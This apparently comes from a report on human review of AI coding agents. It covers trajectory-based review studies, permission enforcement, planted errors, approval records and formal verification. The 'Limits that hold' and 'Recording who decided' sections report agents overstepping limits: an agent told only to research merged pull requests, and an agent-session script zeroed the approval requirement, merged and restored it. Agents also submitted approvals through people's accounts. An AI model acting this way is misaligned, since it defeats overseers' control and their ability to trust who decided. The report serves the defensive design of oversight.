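### Showing reviewers how the agent got there

A reviewer who sees only the finished code has to guess where the agent was unsure. The agent's trajectory, the record of its run, contains the developer's request, the agent's messages, its commands and their results. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, tested whether this record helps reviewers find more problems. The reviewers in the study were AI agents, so it is only indirect evidence about people.

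Three coding agents each attempted 113 programming tasks, producing 339 changes with their trajectories. A model then compared each change with a reference solution that the reviewers never saw, and wrote 882 comments describing problems. In an earlier test of this method on 100 pull requests that people had written and reviewed, the generated comments covered 81% of the concerns the human reviewers had raised.

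Review agents, all using GPT-5.6 Sol, then examined the 339 changes under six conditions. Luo and colleagues ran these agents in two programs and averaged the results across the six combinations of coding agent and review program. "Serious problems" are those that explained why a change failed its task's official tests.

| What the reviewer used | Problems found | Serious problems found | Typical cost per review |
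|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 23.0% | 22.9% | $0.36–0.56 |
| Code and full trajectory | 25.9% | not reported | not reported |
| Code and messages, without commands or results | 29.0% | 30.8% | $0.45–0.60 |
| Code and evidence the reviewer selected from the trajectory | 27.8% | 31.7% | $0.60–0.91 |
| Code and a list of questions drawn from the trajectory | 30.4% | 40.4% | $1.13–2.06 |
| Code first, then the trajectory to challenge the first impression | 27.1% | 32.5% | $0.71–1.06 |

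Giving the reviewers the full trajectory helped little, and in two of the six combinations it made the results slightly worse. The reviewers read only about a tenth of its text. They did best when they first turned the trajectory into a list of questions, each linked to the step that prompted it, and then checked those questions against the code.

One trajectory shows how an agent's message can help a reviewer catch an error by telling them what to test. A coding agent had to add a new way of converting data, and wrote that the new code would still use any conversions that developers had customised. The reviewer tested this with a custom conversion that always returns 999. The new code returned 1, which showed that the agent's assumption was wrong.

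The comparison is flawed because reviewers in the code-only condition didn't see the developer's request either, while the others did. Part of the improvement may come from knowing what the developer asked for, which a team can share by pasting the instruction into the pull request. Luo and colleagues also didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, and the study included only 51 serious problems. Even the best method missed about 70% of all problems, including some that reviewers had found from the code alone.

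People might benefit less than agents because they read more slowly, or because an agent's confident account persuades them. Reading the code first should reduce the second risk. At the shop, the trajectory would show the word "inactive" next to the agent's interpretation of it, so the reviewer could at least see that the agent had made a choice. The team would have to keep these records longer than Claude Code does and remove any passwords or personal data.

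### Limits that hold and mistakes people can undo

Incidents such as the deletions at Replit and PocketOS are already strong evidence for enforcing permissions in software. Manji adds evidence from everyday work at Bashi AI, where an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. Manji's team later accumulated 45 standing corrections for its agents. Software fully enforced only 3 of them and partly enforced 7, while the other 35 existed only as text.

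Agents at the company could also change the rules meant to restrain them. During one deliberate exception to the approval rule, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. Every change to these rules that Manji found in the transcripts came from an agent session. A limit is therefore reliable only if the agent lacks the credentials to change it, which in practice means a person has to be available whenever it needs to change.

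Permissions don't help when the agent is authorized to do the job but has misunderstood it. Making its actions reversible limits the damage. The deletion job could hide the accounts for 60 days before erasing them, so that the shop could restore the account of any subscriber who complained in the meantime. This requires storage and some extra programming, and privacy law may limit how long the shop can keep the data. It also protects only against errors that someone notices within 60 days.

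With a staged release, a team applies a change to a small group first and waits. Suppose that 5% of the accounts on the deletion list belong to paying subscribers, and that one affected subscriber in ten complains within a week. Each deleted account then has a 0.5% chance of leading to a complaint. The chance of at least one complaint from a first batch of *n* accounts is

1 − 0.995^*n*.

The chance that the shop hears at least one complaint is 39% for 100 accounts and over 99% for 1,000. A batch of 100 would harm about five subscribers, but the shop would probably hear nothing and continue. A batch of 1,000 would almost certainly reveal the error, but would harm about 50. The shop can improve on both by having someone check a sample of the first batch against the payment records instead of waiting for complaints.

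A staged release also fails when the fault depends on conditions absent from the early stages, as happened with the update that caused Microsoft's November 2026 outage.

### Keeping reviewers attentive

The simplest way to give reviewers more time for each change is to exempt low-risk changes from human review. If the team with 300 changes a week merges 200 low-risk ones after automated checks alone, reviewers can spend half an hour instead of ten minutes on each of the other 100. Vercel's trial supports this for routine changes, and Anthropic divides changes in a similar way.

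Sorting changes by risk is difficult. A rule based on size or complexity would approve the deletion job without human review, because the job is short, tidy and clearly described. A better rule would be based on the harm a change could do if it were wrong, and would send anything that deletes customer data to a person. People should also read a random sample of the changes classed as low-risk, because otherwise nobody will learn that the rule has misclassified one.

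Rotation replaces a reviewer who has seen hundreds of good changes from an agent with someone who hasn't. In a study by Yu and colleagues, reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, which is one reason to rotate them. But complacency affects busy novices as well as experts, so a newcomer who is just as busy may not be much more careful, and she will know less about that part of the system. The shop would do best to rotate the job among people who all know how its subscriptions work.

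A team might also audit anyone who has approved a long series of changes without an objection, but such a series is only weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose 5% of an agent's changes are faulty and reviewers never object to correct ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors objects to 3% of changes and has a 22% chance of approving 50 in a row, compared with 47% for one who catches only 30% of the errors. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to reread the changes, and even the weaker reviewer will have let through only about two errors in 50 approvals. Two errors are too few to measure the reviewer well, though finding them may make the audit worthwhile.

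A team can measure a reviewer much better with planted errors, because it knows where they are. In airport security, software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag and then tells the screener whether she spotted it. Anthropic's test of permission prompts and the study that slipped cancer cases into a hospital's mammograms both used planted targets and revealed failures that nobody could have seen in the normal records. Anthropic's security team tests new review agents in a similar way.

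To test code review, someone would submit a pull request with a known error through the usual queue. The platform would have to block it from merging even if the reviewer approved it, and the team would tell her about the error afterwards. If she catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate is probably between 36% and 81%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50% to 70%. A small team may therefore need to pool its reviewers' results for several months.

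Planting errors might also make reviewers more alert by making errors less rare. The rational reviewer modeled earlier catches about 10% of errors when 1% of changes are faulty, and 32% when planted errors raise that share to 5%. The experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined suggest a much smaller benefit. Under their estimate of how strongly people respond to rarity, her catch rate would rise only to about 14%, so measurement is the better reason to plant errors.

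The test shows only how well reviewers catch the kinds of errors that are planted. Reversed conditions and swapped signs are easy to plant, but a reviewer who catches all of them may still miss a misunderstood business term, so the shop would also need to include a few changes that run without faults but do the wrong thing. Each planted error also takes review time, and reviewers may resent the practice if managers use the results to rank them.

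### Recording who decided

When agents submit approvals through people's accounts, as they did at Bashi AI, a team first needs to give each agent its own account. Manji warns that this isn't enough on GitHub, because an account with permission to open pull requests can also submit reviews, so the approval rule has to exclude agents. GitHub lets a project list the "code owners" who must approve changes to particular files, and a team can put only people on that list. Agents can still comment and review, but their approvals don't meet the requirement.

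The team also needs to record who made the decision behind each approval, through a channel that no agent can use, because an agent's own note about its authority proves little. A reviewer whose approval depends on a condition should request changes instead of approving, because the platform treats a conditional approval as a full one.

These steps cost little money but are less convenient, since a technical lead can no longer have an agent clear a queue of approvals overnight. Manji had not yet tested them. Only one of the eight items on Manji's checklist for other teams was in place during the study. It required merge tools to read the result of the specific required check instead of a summary. Manji planned to adopt separate identities before the company's audit.

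### When remedies get in each other's way

Several of these practices use up the attention that others depend on. Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after they had seen many approval prompts, so a team that adds prompts for harmless commands makes the dangerous ones easier to miss. Sandboxes and command blocks don't cause this problem, because they work whether or not anyone is paying attention.

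Bashi AI had a similar problem with its approvals. GitHub cancelled approvals whenever the code changed, so that each one covered the exact code the team merged. In less than three weeks it cancelled 106 approvals, affecting a quarter of the pull requests, and reviewers approved nearly all of these pull requests again. In 29 cases the only change was an update from the main branch. One engineer said approving an unchanged pull request again took "close to zero effort". The rule protects against late changes, but it also gives people practice in approving without reading. A team could reduce this by updating the branch before asking for a review.

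Letting low-risk changes skip review gives reviewers more time for risky ones, but it also removes one of the ways they learn how the system works. Trajectories, specifications and decision records all give reviewers more to read in the same amount of time. A team that adopts all these practices at once could end up with worse reviews, so it makes sense to add one at a time and check whether reviewers catch a larger share of planted errors.

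### Replacing human reading with proof

Yang and colleagues conclude from their tests of review agents that people are still needed alongside them. The most ambitious alternative is to stop relying on human attention for correctness and use formal verification, which offers a stronger guarantee than any reviewer. Someone writes a specification in mathematical language, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program meets it, with the same rigor no matter how many changes it has already checked.

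Formal proofs about software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the project automatically converted these tests into specifications, and Claude then wrote about 180 million lines of proof. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) says the proofs cover 239 entry points in the libraries and all inputs under 64 megabytes.

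The proofs cover every input in that range, while a fuzz test can cover only a tiny part of it, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. While writing the proofs, Claude found and helped to fix hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. A person reading the code could add almost nothing to what the proofs show about whether these programs can crash on such inputs.

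Other projects are extending the method. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging service Signal down to the machine instructions, with over three million lines of proof. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on the type of processor found in most PCs and servers. Because these proofs apply to the finished machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler.

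Even with a formal proof, people still have to trust the definitions in the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, and the proof checker itself (Keles, 2026, *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*). The Anthropic proofs, for example, depend on models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux. Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the property that was proved. The proof that the libraries don't crash on certain inputs doesn't rule out wrong answers.

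At the shop, an agent could prove that the deletion job never crashes, and even that it deletes every account with no login for 24 months and no others. Both proofs would be valid, but the job would still delete the subscribers' accounts. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification and the model. They work for a company that sells verification, but the shop's case supports their argument.

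A proof can also pass the checker while establishing very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language that lets a programmer state what a result must satisfy and have the computer prove that it does. They tested the system on simple coding problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one set of problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no statement about the result, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to a separate specification. For most of the accepted programs, Dafny had checked matters such as whether the program would finish, but had not proved that its answer was right.

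The original system's instructions had not asked for such statements, so the result is a reason to be careful with the word "verified" more than a criticism of the model. The 1.9% also leaves out useful statements that don't refer to the specification by name. Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which ties every proof to a specification. On two sets of problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. In their example of how this can happen, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 meets that specification.

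A team can catch a weak specification by giving it wrong answers and checking whether it rejects them. The shop could write down ten customers, including one who pays but never logs in, and check which of them the specification allows the job to delete. This takes a few minutes and needs no mathematics, but someone has to think of including that customer.

Theorem's *lf-lean* makes the best case that proof can reduce this human work too. Theorem used AI to translate programs from one proof language to another, and people defined only once how to generate the specification for any translation. After that, human oversight stayed the same however many programs the AI translated. The evidence is convincing for translation, where success always means that the new program does what the old one did. The method would also suit a team that rewrites old code without changing its behaviour. A team that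 adds new features has no such standard, because each feature involves a new decision about what customers should get.

Formal proof could make human review easier. A reviewer who trusts the proof checker can skip several hundred lines of code and spend a half-hour review on the specification, which may be a single page. If the specification is in plain enough language, people outside engineering, such as the sales department, can read it too.
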